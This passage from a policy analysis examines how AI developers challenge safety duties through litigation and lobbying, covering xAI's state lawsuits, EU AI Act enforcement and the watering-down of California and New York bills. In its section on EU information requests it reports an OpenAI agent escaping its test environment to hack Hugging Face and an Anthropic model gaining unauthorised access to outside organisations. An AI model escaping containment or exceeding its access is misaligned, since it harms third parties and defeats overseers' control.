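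xAI appealed, and Bernal paused the case in his own court. The Ninth Circuit had not published a decision by 28 November, and the duty remains in force. The appeal concerns only temporary relief, so a win for California would not end the case.

The test the Ninth Circuit chooses could matter more than who wins, because lower courts would probably apply it if someone challenged SB 53, California's frontier AI law. A safety framework calls for more judgement than a list of data sources, because the developer has to explain which dangers it takes seriously and what it plans to do about them. That looks somewhat more like the reports in *X Corp.* California could therefore win on AB 2013 and still have a difficult case over SB 53.

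### Colorado's duty of reasonable care

Colorado's 2024 law, SB 24-205, imposes a duty to take "reasonable care" against algorithmic discrimination. It was due to take effect on 30 June 2026. PPC Land's *xAI sues Colorado to block AI bias law claiming First Amendment violations* reports that xAI challenged the law on 9 April on four constitutional grounds: free speech, interstate commerce, due process and equal protection.

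The vagueness claim quoted in *XAI Sues Colorado AG To Halt State's AI Act* (Mealey's) focused on the terms "high-risk artificial intelligence system", "algorithmic discrimination" and "historical discrimination". These were sensible targets. American courts have long decided what reasonable care means in negligence cases, so a developer is more likely to succeed by challenging the definition of the harm than the standard of care.

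A safety statute that required reasonable care against "catastrophic risk" without defining the term would have the same weakness. SB 53 avoids much of this problem by defining the term partly with numbers, including more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

xAI also complained that Colorado had left key terms for its attorney general to settle through later rules, as Baker Botts' *xAI Sues to Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date* explains. Since the attorney general alone could enforce the law, the company said, this invited arbitrary enforcement. Rules can cure vagueness, but a state that hasn't finished writing them when a company sues can't rely on them in its defence.

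xAI's speech claim was more ambitious. The company said the law would make developers "embed the state's preferred views into the very fabric of AI systems", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Elon Musk’s xAI Sues Colorado Over AI Anti-Discrimination Law* (2026). It asked for strict scrutiny and relied on two recent Supreme Court decisions, according to JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill*. In *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), the Court held that Colorado could not make a web designer create wedding websites that expressed messages she disagreed with. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), it said that social media companies express themselves when they choose and arrange other people's posts. xAI's argument treats training and tuning a model as a similar kind of expression.

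The other two claims matter less for safety duties. xAI objected that the law could apply wherever an AI system affected a Colorado resident, but in a 2023 case about California's pork standards, the Supreme Court rejected a broad ban on state laws that have effects in other states. The equal protection claim challenged an exemption for systems used to increase diversity or redress past discrimination, and a law about biological weapons would have no such exemption.

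### A halt and a repeal without a ruling

On 24 April the US Justice Department moved to join the case on xAI's side. It argued that the exemption was an unconstitutional double standard, according to LexisNexis (2026). LexisNexis described the move as the Trump administration's first formal challenge to a state AI law since an executive order threatened such action the previous December.

xAI and Colorado then jointly asked the court to suspend the case deadlines and halt enforcement until it had dealt with a motion for a preliminary injunction, which xAI had not yet filed. The court agreed on 27 April, as Gibson (2026), in *xAI v. Weiser*, records. Accounts differ on how far the halt extended. Faegre Drinker (2026) describes an order that stopped Colorado from enforcing any alleged violations, while ChatAI's *xAI vs. Colorado* (2026) describes a promise not to investigate or take action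 against xAI until 14 days after a ruling on the injunction.

Colorado repealed the law on 14 May and replaced it with SB 26-189, according to LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026). The new law applies from 1 January 2027, so the 2024 version never took effect. The attorney general scheduled a 26 October hearing on rules under the new law. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reported that xAI's lawsuit was continuing and enforcement was still on hold.

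The halt came 18 days after xAI sued, and the repeal came 17 days after that. xAI had escaped the duty, at least for the rest of the year, before any judge ruled on whether the law was vague.

It is hard to know how much of this the lawsuit caused. Colorado's governor and attorney general had both expressed reservations about the law, and legislators had already tried to amend it, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. The attorney general had little to lose from a pause, since he had doubts about the law, legislators were considering replacing it, and the federal government was challenging it. A regulator that believed in the duty it enforced would have had more reason to fight, but it would still have needed legislators to keep the duty in place.

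### Minnesota's ban on fake nude images

xAI's third case shows what can happen when a state does defend its law. Minnesota prohibited website operators and software developers from letting users make realistic fake nude images of identifiable people. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* puts the penalty at $500,000 per violation. xAI sued on 27 July, five days before the ban took effect, and relied on free speech.

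On 31 July, Judge Donovan Frank refused xAI an emergency order against Minnesota's AI nudification ban, and on 4 September he refused a preliminary injunction. xAI had waited nearly three months after the governor signed the law, which the judge took as a sign that the company did not face irreparable harm. He said a company with a genuine fear of such harm would have acted more quickly (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban*, 2026). He did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win. Days later he also refused to suspend the ban during the appeal (Miller, *xAI loses bid to freeze Minnesota AI 'nudify' law during appeal*, 2026).

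On 2 October the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Minnesota and nearby states, suspended the ban while xAI appeals. The one-sentence order gave no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026), so there is almost no way to tell which arguments the court accepted. xAI had lost three times in the lower court but still got the ban suspended about two months after it took effect.

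xAI says that its image tool already has "rigorous protections" against such pictures, as MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026) reports. It may have sued partly because those protections can fail, and $500,000 per violation would add up quickly if many users got around them. A frontier developer with good but imperfect safeguards would have the same worry about a duty to prevent every instance of misuse. A duty to take reasonable care would be easier for it to accept.

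### Why speech claims may be the greater threat

A state can often answer a vagueness claim by adding a definition, a list or guidance, but these don't help much against a speech claim. Minnesota's ban described the forbidden images fairly precisely, and California could specify every line of a training-data summary and would still be making developers publish one. More detail can even help the developer's case, because it shows exactly what the state wants the company to say or not say.

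Speech claims also put more of the burden on the state. A company that alleges vagueness has to show that it can't tell what the law requires. If the court applies strict or intermediate scrutiny to a speech claim, the state has to justify the law and may need evidence it never collected. Speech claims also make it easier to get an injunction before trial, because the Supreme Court said in *Elrod v. Burns* (1976) that losing First Amendment freedoms even briefly is irreparable harm. Judge Frank's decision shows that a company can weaken its claim of irreparable harm by waiting too long.

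States have good answers to these lawsuits. In the Minnesota case, the state Attorney General's Office pointed out that a company challenging an entire law before anyone has enforced it faces a heavy burden under *Moody*, because it must show that the law's unconstitutional uses substantially outweigh its legitimate ones. That is difficult if most uses of the law would prevent fake nude images of real people or assistance with biological weapons.

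The largest unsettled question is whether building a model is expression. A developer can argue that it decides how its model should answer, much as an editor decides what to print. A state can reply that nobody at the company chooses the individual sentences, and that a safeguard is a product feature like a brake. Justice Barrett asked a related question in *Moody*, which the Court has not answered: whether a person makes an expressive choice when a platform leaves moderation decisions to an AI tool.

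A state can more easily defend a duty about testing than one about a model's answers, against speech claims as well as vagueness claims. A speech claim is much more plausible if the state orders a developer to make its model refuse certain questions about biological weapons.

The state could still win. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court applied a demanding test and upheld a ban on giving terrorist groups training and expert advice, even for peaceful purposes. Preventing mass deaths is about as strong an interest as a government can have. But the state would need evidence that the refusals reduce the danger and don't block much legitimate science. A developer could contest that evidence for years because it has better access to the model.

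A goal-setting rule may hold up better against a free-speech challenge than a prescriptive one. If the law requires reasonable care to stop people from getting usable weapon instructions, the developer can choose between having its model refuse requests, checking who its users are, and limiting what the model learns in training. Because the state dictates less of what the model says, the developer has a weaker claim that the law restricts speech. It has a stronger claim that the law is too vague, though, since it is less certain what will satisfy the state.

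## Enforcing open duties on AI model providers in the European Union

The European Union has gone further than any American state. It has an open-ended safety duty for the most capable AI models, which the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce through its AI Office since August 2026. By early December the Commission had sent formal questions to developers but had not announced a formal case against any. The best evidence of how developers would react to a decision comes from two other EU laws, which large technology companies have been contesting in court since 2023.

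### The duty in Article 55

Article 55 of the AI Act covers general-purpose models "with systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The provider, meaning the company that puts the model on the EU market, must "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level", including risks from developing, selling or using the model (RGPD, *Article 55*). The Act applies to these providers wherever they are based (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

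The Act defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to the most capable models and has a significant impact on the EU market. The impact can come from the models' reach or from foreseeable harm to matters such as public health, safety or fundamental rights, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*. Examples in the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) include biological and chemical incidents, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation.

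The Act sets no limit on mitigation, so read literally it would require a provider to mitigate every possible systemic risk, whatever the cost. EU judges would almost certainly interpret the duty using the general principle of proportionality, which stops authorities from demanding more than their aim requires. The Commission would then have to argue about where the limit lies, as ONR does with "adequate", but without decades of practice to draw on.

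### The code of practice and who signed it

The voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI supplies much of the missing detail, though it largely lets developers choose how much risk is acceptable. Its safety and security chapter contains ten commitments, including one to write a safety framework. Some are quite precise. For instance, a developer has five days to report that its model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach.

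Breaking the code is not in itself an offence, but the European Commission has endorsed the code as an adequate way to show compliance with the Act, according to the Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which also lists the signatories.

| Position | Developers |
|---|---|
| Signed the whole code | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and 15 others |
| Signed only the safety and security chapter | xAI |
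| Publicly refused | Meta |
| Not on the Commission's list | Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, among others |

xAI called the parts it didn't sign "profoundly detrimental to innovation", as quoted in The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). That fits its lawsuit against California's training-data law.

Refusing to sign the code of practice doesn't release a company from Article 55. The second paragraph of *Article 55* requires a provider that follows neither the code nor an official European standard to show "alternative adequate means of compliance". Meta didn't sign, so it has to persuade the Commission that its own methods are adequate, whereas OpenAI, a signatory, can point to a code the Commission has already accepted. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories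 could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines.

A company that expects to go to court might still prefer not to sign. A signatory's framework gives the Commission a written promise to compare with the company's conduct, much as ONR could compare Sellafield's conduct with its approved security plan. A company that doesn't sign makes fewer such promises, and although it has to explain its methods, the Commission would still have to prove an infringement before fining it.

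### Which powers are in force

The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The AI Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU AI Act, did not postpone them. It did delay the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

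Models that were already on the market in August 2025 get more time, with the rules becoming enforceable for them in August 2027, according to *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Hill, 2025). Frontier developers replace their models so quickly that this exception protects few of the important ones.

| Step | What the Commission can do | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Information request (Article 91) | Require documents and answers | The request must have a stated legal basis and purpose |
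| Evaluation (Article 92) | Test a model itself or through independent experts | The information received is insufficient, or the Commission is investigating a systemic risk |
| Request for measures (Article 93) | Require the provider to reduce a risk | An evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern |
| Restriction, withdrawal or recall (Article 93) | Limit access to a model or remove it from the EU market | The measure must be necessary |
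| Fine (Article 101) | Charge up to 3% of yearly worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The provider acted intentionally or negligently and has had a hearing |

Article 93, as legislators adopted it in 2024, sets the condition for requiring mitigation. Under this condition, the Commission normally has to test a model before it can order safeguards under Article 55. An ONR inspector who wants a specification does not have to run a test first.

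### Information requests and the first disputed case

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect. Providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about Article 55, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the Commission asked about protection against theft, outside evaluators' access to models and how developers monitor use. The Commission also asked more than 30 companies about copyright. If a company doesn't answer, the Commission can send another request and then fine the company.

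The Commission's questions became more specific after two incidents during the summer. An OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office thought them insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments and safeguards. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

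The Commission has not formally opened proceedings, although Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) called the matter an investigation. A Commission spokesperson said it had only sent requests and was assessing the replies. According to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026), Bloomberg reported that proceedings could open in December or January.

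If they do open, the first argument will probably be about whether the Act applies. It exempts research, testing and development before a model's release, but not testing in real-world conditions. Lawyers told the press that this exemption puts the two incidents outside the Act. The Commission could answer that Article 55 expressly covers risks from a model's "development", and that an agent loose on the internet is operating in real-world conditions. The companies could reply that "real-world testing" means a planned trial, so an agent's escape doesn't count.

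The companies seem to have the better reading for a model they had not yet released, but a much weaker one for a model already on sale. A ruling for them would leave a large gap, because some of the most serious loss-of-control risks arise before release.

### Evaluations, withdrawal and fines

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets the procedure for evaluating a model, under which the European Commission can demand access to source code, model weights and the infrastructure that runs the model. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging that would reveal what the Commission's testers are doing. This would make it harder for the developer to tailor its behaviour to the test.

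The AI Office is short of staff. Its evaluation unit had 36 people just before enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Around 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). The Commission can hire outside experts, and its Scientific Panel of 60 specialists can issue an alert that allows the Commission to start an evaluation (Future of Life Institute, *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*).

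A Commission spokesman said in September that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In an emergency, the procedural regulation lets the Commission keep a model off the market without waiting for a full investigation, if there is a risk of serious damage and the evidence suggests, at first sight, that the provider has broken the Act. This power is the nearest EU equivalent to a British prohibition notice, but it requires some evidence of a breach as well as danger.

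The 3% ceiling on fines is higher than the €15 million alternative for any company with turnover above €500 million. OpenAI's turnover is at least $20 billion a year, so its ceiling is at least $600 million. That is more than the $1 million per violation under California's SB 53, but only about 11 days of OpenAI's revenue.

The European Commission's *Article 101* allows the Commission to impose the same maximum fine for an incomplete answer, a refusal to give access to a model, or a failure to carry out a requested measure. These breaches are much easier to prove than inadequate mitigation, so a cautious enforcer might well bring its first case over one of them. Two of the three charges against Sellafield concerned missed annual checks for the same reason.

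Before it fines a company, the Commission must send preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. It has five years from the conduct to impose the fine, as the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) sets out. Article 101 also mentions a "periodic penalty payment", the daily charge that EU regulators use against companies that keep disobeying, but gives no rate for it. A developer charged by the day would certainly raise this omission.

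### How a developer would contest a decision

A company can ask the General Court in Luxembourg to annul a Commission decision. The company has two months to file, plus ten days that the court's rules add for distance. It can argue that the Commission lacked the power, broke an essential procedural rule, misread the law or misused its authority. The loser can appeal to the Court of Justice, but only on points of law.

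Under Article 101, the court has "unlimited jurisdiction" over fines, so it can replace a fine with a higher or lower one. If the Commission orders a provider to withdraw a model, the court can decide only whether the Commission acted lawfully. On technical questions, EU judges check whether the evidence is accurate, complete and capable of supporting the Commission's conclusion, but they don't redo the assessment.

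The EU courts also normally judge a decision on the facts that existed when the Commission made it. Under the British *Chevron* case, a tribunal can consider later tests as evidence of the facts at the time of a decision. A developer could argue for the same approach in Luxembourg, but it would have more difficulty because the court there reviews the Commission's reasoning rather than deciding afresh whether the model was dangerous.

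Challenging a decision in court does not suspend it. The company has to request suspension and show an arguable case, serious and irreparable harm before judgment, and a balance of interests in its favour. Lost revenue alone rarely counts as irreparable, because money can usually make up for it later. A company contesting a fine can normally provide a bank guarantee instead of paying while the case continues. An AI developer would therefore gain little time by contesting an order to withdraw a model, whereas an appeal against a British improvement notice automatically suspends the notice.

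The principle of legal certainty requires EU law to be clear enough for people to know their duties. A company contesting a fine can ask the court to disapply the underlying provision because it is too vague, which British judges cannot do to an Act of Parliament. However, this argument seldom succeeds for businesses that can afford lawyers.

*AC-Treuhand v Commission* (2015) is the most useful precedent. The Commission had fined a Swiss consultancy that organised meetings for a price-fixing cartel but did not sell the products itself. The firm argued that it could not have foreseen that the ban on anti-competitive agreements covered a mere consultant. The Court of Justice disagreed, although EU judges had not yet ruled on that precise question when the firm acted. It held that a professional firm should have expected the ban to apply to its conduct, if necessary after taking legal advice.

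In *Schenker* (2013), another competition case, the court added that bad legal advice does not excuse an infringement. If the same approach applies to the AI Act, a developer could not avoid a fine just because nobody had enforced Article 55 before or because its lawyers had approved its safeguards. The developer would have a stronger defence if the Commission had accepted similar safeguards from a rival, or had encouraged the practice it was now punishing.

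### The record under the Digital Services and Digital Markets Acts

The Digital Services Act (DSA) requires large platforms to manage risks such as the spread of illegal content, and the Digital Markets Act (DMA) restricts how dominant platforms, called gatekeepers, treat rivals and users. Companies have been selective about what they contest. The Commission designated the first 19 services under the DSA in April 2023, and only Zalando and Amazon, for its store, challenged those designations in court. Three of the first six gatekeepers under the DMA challenged their designations: Apple, Meta and ByteDance, which owned TikTok. But all three companies that received the first fines under the two laws challenged them in court.

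The following challenges reached judgment in the General Court by the end of 2025.

| Company | Decision challenged | Main grounds | Result | Time from filing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | DMA designation | TikTok's position was not entrenched; rights of defence; equal treatment | Lost, July 2024 | 8 months, on a fast track |
| Zalando | DSA designation | Wrong count of users; legal certainty; equal treatment | Lost, September 2025 | 26 months |
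| Meta and TikTok, in separate cases | DSA supervisory fees | Wrong method, adopted in the wrong kind of legal act | Won, September 2025 | About 19 months |
| Amazon | DSA designation | Freedom to run a business; property; equal treatment; free expression | Lost, November 2025 | 28 months |

Zalando's case tested legal certainty most directly. The retailer, which sells its own goods alongside other merchants' goods, said the DSA did not make clear which visitors counted as users of the platform. Since Zalando could not separate the visitors who counted from those who did not, the court let the Commission count all of them, more than 83 million.

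Meta and TikTok won a case against the Commission over the yearly fee that platforms pay for their own supervision. The Commission had set out the method for calculating the fee in its individual fee decisions. The court held that the method was an essential element of the fee, so the Commission should have adopted it in a delegated act, a more formal kind of legislation that the European Parliament and member states can block. Meta and TikTok still had to pay, because the court kept the fees in place for up to 12 months so that the Commission could correct the mistake.

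The same kind of argument could be used against the AI Office. The DSA and DMA themselves provide for emergency measures, but the AI Office's power to keep a model off the market before opening a case appears in a procedural regulation. That regulation rests partly on a clause in Article 101 about "detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards". A developer could argue that banning a product is too important to count as procedure. The Commission would reply that Article 93 already allows it to restrict a model. The developer's argument seems plausible, and stronger than a general complaint that Article 55 is vague.

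Amazon's case also shows how hard it is to win a suspension. In September 2023 the General Court's president let the company postpone publishing a searchable archive of its advertisements. The Court of Justice reversed this six months later. It accepted that Amazon might suffer serious harm, but gave more weight to the public interest in applying the law on time. ByteDance's request for a suspension also failed.

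On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, the first fine under the DSA. It found that X's paid blue ticks misled users about who was verified, that its advertising archive was inadequate, and that it obstructed researchers' access to public data. X challenged the decision in court in February 2026, alleging a superficial investigation, procedural errors, a strained reading of the law and breaches of its rights of defence. Apple and Meta had already challenged their April 2025 DMA fines of €500 million and €200 million respectively.

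The Commission had also been investigating X since December 2023 over its handling of illegal content and disinformation. In these areas, the DSA requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against systemic risks, a duty that resembles Article 55 far more closely than the rule on advertising archives does. Yet the Commission took almost two years to issue its first fine, which was for breaking the narrower rules.

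### What this predicts about AI developers

The first large fine under the AI Act will very probably end up in court, because the companies are rich, the law is new, and a judgment would affect every later case. Requests for information will probably cause less litigation, because answering takes little effort and refusing, even on arguable grounds, could itself bring a fine of up to 3% of turnover.

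The record is less useful for predicting who would win. Most of the judgments so far concern who falls under the law and how the Commission calculates a fee. None of the five cases in the table required the court to decide whether a company had done enough about a systemic risk. The outcome of a dispute over Article 55 would depend on that question, and the developer would hold most of the evidence.

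Litigation would also probably outlast the model at issue. If the Commission opened a case in January 2027, and the investigation took as long as X's and the court case as long as Amazon's, the fine would come around the end of 2028 and the first judgment in mid-2031. The investigation is the delay that helps a developer most, since a final order binds the developer even while it challenges the order in court. Emergency measures and negotiated commitments therefore matter more than the size of the eventual fine.

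The TikTok Lite case is encouraging. In April 2024 the Commission opened a DSA case over an app that rewarded people for watching videos, and threatened to suspend the rewards. TikTok suspended them two days later. In August the Commission made TikTok's promise to permanently withdraw the scheme from the EU binding. Article 93 of the AI Act allows similar commitments. But TikTok gave up one feature in a few countries, and a frontier developer would be much less willing to withdraw its main model.

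Companies can also comply with an order while challenging it in court. Apple changed its App Store terms in June 2025 to avoid daily penalties and challenged the fine the following month. An AI developer could add the safeguards the Commission demanded and still ask the court to declare the demand unlawful.

A developer could also keep a product out of Europe. In 2024 Meta withheld from the EU its Llama models that handle images, blaming unpredictable regulation, and Apple delayed several AI features there because of the Digital Markets Act. A developer that does this gives up European sales but avoids having to defend its safeguards in the EU's courts. Someone elsewhere could still use the model to attack Europeans.

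## Lobbying and political pressure on the duty and the regulator

A developer can lobby politicians to change a duty instead of fighting it in court. Legislators can cut the duty from a bill before it passes, and a national government can try to override a state law afterwards. Politicians can also press the regulator to ask for less without changing the duty itself. In the United States, opponents of open-ended AI duties have had the most success before enactment, since the frontier AI laws of both California and New York ended up without a duty of care. Pressure on the regulator is easier to study in Britain, where ministers are changing how ONR works.

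### How "reasonable care" dropped out of California's law

California legislators passed SB 1047 in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the next month. Under the adequacy duty in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), the developer of a model that cost more than $100 million to train would have had to take "reasonable care" to implement "appropriate safeguards" against critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. The developer could not have released the model if there was an "unreasonable risk" of such harm. The bill listed four factors that would help a court judge reasonable care without settling the question, including how faithfully the developer had followed its own safety protocol and how that protocol compared with other developers'.

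Legislators had already softened the wording of California's SB 1047. An earlier draft exempted a model from some duties if its developer could "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability. Legislators changed this to "provide reasonable assurance", and the final bill used a standard of reasonable care, which the blogger Zvi described in *Guide to SB 1047* as the default in common law.

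The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) still called the bill "troublingly vague" and warned that constitutional challenges would tie it up in litigation. The Markup (2024) reported a similar complaint in a letter from more than 130 startup founders. The California Chamber of Commerce asked in its *Floor Alert* (2024) whether releasing a model could ever be reasonable if the developer couldn't rule out a catastrophe caused by someone else. It could be, because reasonable care has never meant removing every risk. Brookings replied that AI developers already owed reasonable care under ordinary negligence law, so the bill mostly clarified what that duty meant for them.

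The most careful objection came from a developer that shared the bill's aims. In a letter dated 23 July 2024, Anthropic (2024) offered to support SB 1047 if legislators stopped the state from suing over the quality of a company's safety plan before any harm had happened. Such lawsuits might suit a mature industry, it argued, but AI safety had no settled best practice and officials could easily demand the wrong thing. Anthropic cited its own experience. Its leaders had spent months drafting its Responsible Scaling Policy, and found many ambiguities the first time they applied it to a product. The company proposed this instead:

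- A developer must publish a safety plan, but the state does not control what is in it.
- Before a catastrophe, the state can act if the developer fails to publish or follow its plan, lies about it, or creates an imminent catastrophic risk.
- After a catastrophe, a developer shares liability if its plan fell short of best practice and the shortfall contributed to the harm.

Anthropic's argument is strong against detailed rules, because the state should avoid prescribing a method if nobody knows which is best. It is weaker against an open duty, because "reasonable care" doesn't prescribe a method. Liability after the event is also a poor deterrent for the worst accidents, because the damage could exceed everything the company owns. ONR's powers are valuable largely because it can use them before an accident.

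Legislators accepted much of the proposal. According to Brookings, they amended the bill's enforcement terms at Anthropic's request. The final text lets the attorney general seek the main fines on developers only once critical harm is imminent or has occurred, but allows an injunction for any violation. Brookings slightly overstates the change by applying the limit to all suits. In a second letter in August, Anthropic (2024) still noted that outside auditors would have to measure "reasonable care".

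Newsom's main stated reason for the veto concerned one of the bill's most precise features, its size threshold, rather than vagueness. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) quotes him objecting that the bill imposed strict standards on large models even for basic functions, regardless of whether anyone used them in high-risk settings. Other opponents objected to regulating developers at all. NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024) argued that the state should regulate misuse instead of model development.

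Newsom then convened a group of experts, and SB 53 followed in 2025. An analysis by the California State Assembly called it "light-touch" and narrower than its predecessor. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires a large developer to write, publish and comply with a framework describing how it "approaches" catastrophic risk, but the law sets no standard of care.

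SB 53 is close to the first two parts of Anthropic's 2024 proposal and omits the third, liability after a catastrophe. It allows 15 days for reporting most serious incidents, the period Anthropic had wanted instead of 72 hours. The resemblance doesn't prove that the proposal led to these terms, because the expert group's report came in between, but developers clearly got a law much closer to what one of them had asked for.

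### How "unreasonable risk" dropped out of New York's law

New York legislators passed the RAISE Act, which contained a similar duty, in June 2025. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) required "appropriate safeguards" and banned the release of any model that would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Its definition of critical harm included a threshold of at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, but the act left open how much risk of such harm was unreasonable.

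Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December only after legislators agreed to rewrite it. *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025) reports that technology companies had lobbied aggressively and that Hochul said the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". Her opening offer copied SB 53 almost word for word, according to *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (City & State New York, 2025). The sponsors won back the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and a new oversight office, but not the ban on releasing unsafe models. One sponsor, Senator Andrew Gounardes, accused technology and venture capital firms of trying to "literally write their own AI safety laws". The industry group Tech:NYC (2025) welcomed the rewrite because it reduced differences between states.

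Hochul signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

| | SB 1047, as passed in 2024 | SB 53 | RAISE, as passed in June 2025 | RAISE, as amended in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard for safeguards | "Reasonable care" | The developer's own framework | "Appropriate safeguards" against unreasonable risk | The developer's own framework |
| Ban on release | If risk is "unreasonable" | None | If risk is "unreasonable" | None |
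| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No | No | No |
| Usual deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine on a developer | 10% of the model's computing cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

Under SB 1047, a developer that had spent $1 billion on computing for a model could have faced a first fine of up to $100 million, a hundred times the limit in SB 53. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) also lists audits and whistleblower protections among the provisions cut from New York's law. The text that passed in June 2025 has neither, so legislators had probably removed them earlier.

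Some of the old language remains where it creates no duty. The New York State Legislature's *A. 9449*, the Assembly's text of the amendment, mentions "reasonable precaution" and "due care" only in its introductory findings. The law also requires a developer to describe how it reviews the "adequacy" of its safeguards, but does not require the safeguards to be adequate.

### Federal pressure on state laws

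President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws on 11 December 2025, eight days before Hochul signed the RAISE Act. The order directed the attorney general to form a task force to challenge such laws in court. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that the order also threatened states with the loss of federal broadband money.

An executive order cannot cancel a state law. The Justice Department must persuade a judge that the law violates the Constitution or conflicts with a federal statute, and Congress has not passed a frontier AI statute. But the threat of litigation can lead a state to back down without a ruling. The department joined xAI's case against Colorado in April 2026, and the state repealed its law three weeks later, although other pressures contributed. New York, which has far more money and a governor willing to defy the order, went ahead with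 its own law.

Congress could do much more by passing a federal statute that overrides (pre-empts) state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Cooley noted in March 2026 that the White House was again urging Congress to pre-empt the states.

Companies have a reasonable argument for a single national law, since complying with fifty different laws would be wasteful. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 partly on the ground that AI regulation should be federal, according to Fortune (2024). But a federal law that only blocked state laws would leave no duty in place, and copying SB 53 nationally would preserve its weaknesses. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) criticizes the law for having no systematic way to check compliance, which leaves the state to rely on journalists,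 whistleblowers and its attorney general's suspicions.

### Campaign money and the midterms

The industry's main campaign group in 2026 was Leading the Future, a super PAC, which can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but cannot give money to candidates. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, whose firm had attacked SB 1047, each gave it $12.5 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry's $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026) reported that the group planned to spend $125 million to help establish a national framework for AI, and that all three candidates it backed in the first Republican primaries won. By late June it had raised more than $100 million and entered nearly 30 races (Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026)).

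Pro-safety groups, such as Public First Action, had money too. They had spent nearly $28 million by June, compared with $22 million by "pro-innovation" groups, according to Fortune (2026), which used figures compiled by Transformer. Fortune concluded that AI companies were getting very little in return across 35 elections. Leading the Future still had $31 million available in July, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026).

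Axios also judged in July that candidates were not clearly winning or losing on AI alone. These early results are some evidence against the idea that AI companies can simply buy the law they want. Election results can't show whether legislators avoided strong bills because they feared a well-funded opponent.

The industry can also afford to lose and try again. Leading the Future's planned $125 million is a little over two days of OpenAI's revenue at its 2025 rate. Developers do not all take the same position on regulation, however. Fortune placed Anthropic on the side favouring widespread regulation and OpenAI on the other, yet Anthropic asked California to narrow enforcement in 2024. A company can want regulation in general and still lobby against letting a regulator overrule its judgement.

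### The review of nuclear regulation

Britain has kept its adequacy duties for nuclear sites, but ministers want ONR and the industry to apply them differently. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce, led by the economist John Fingleton, made 47 recommendations in November 2025. In March 2026 the UK government committed to carrying them out by the end of 2027, subject to Parliament's timetable.

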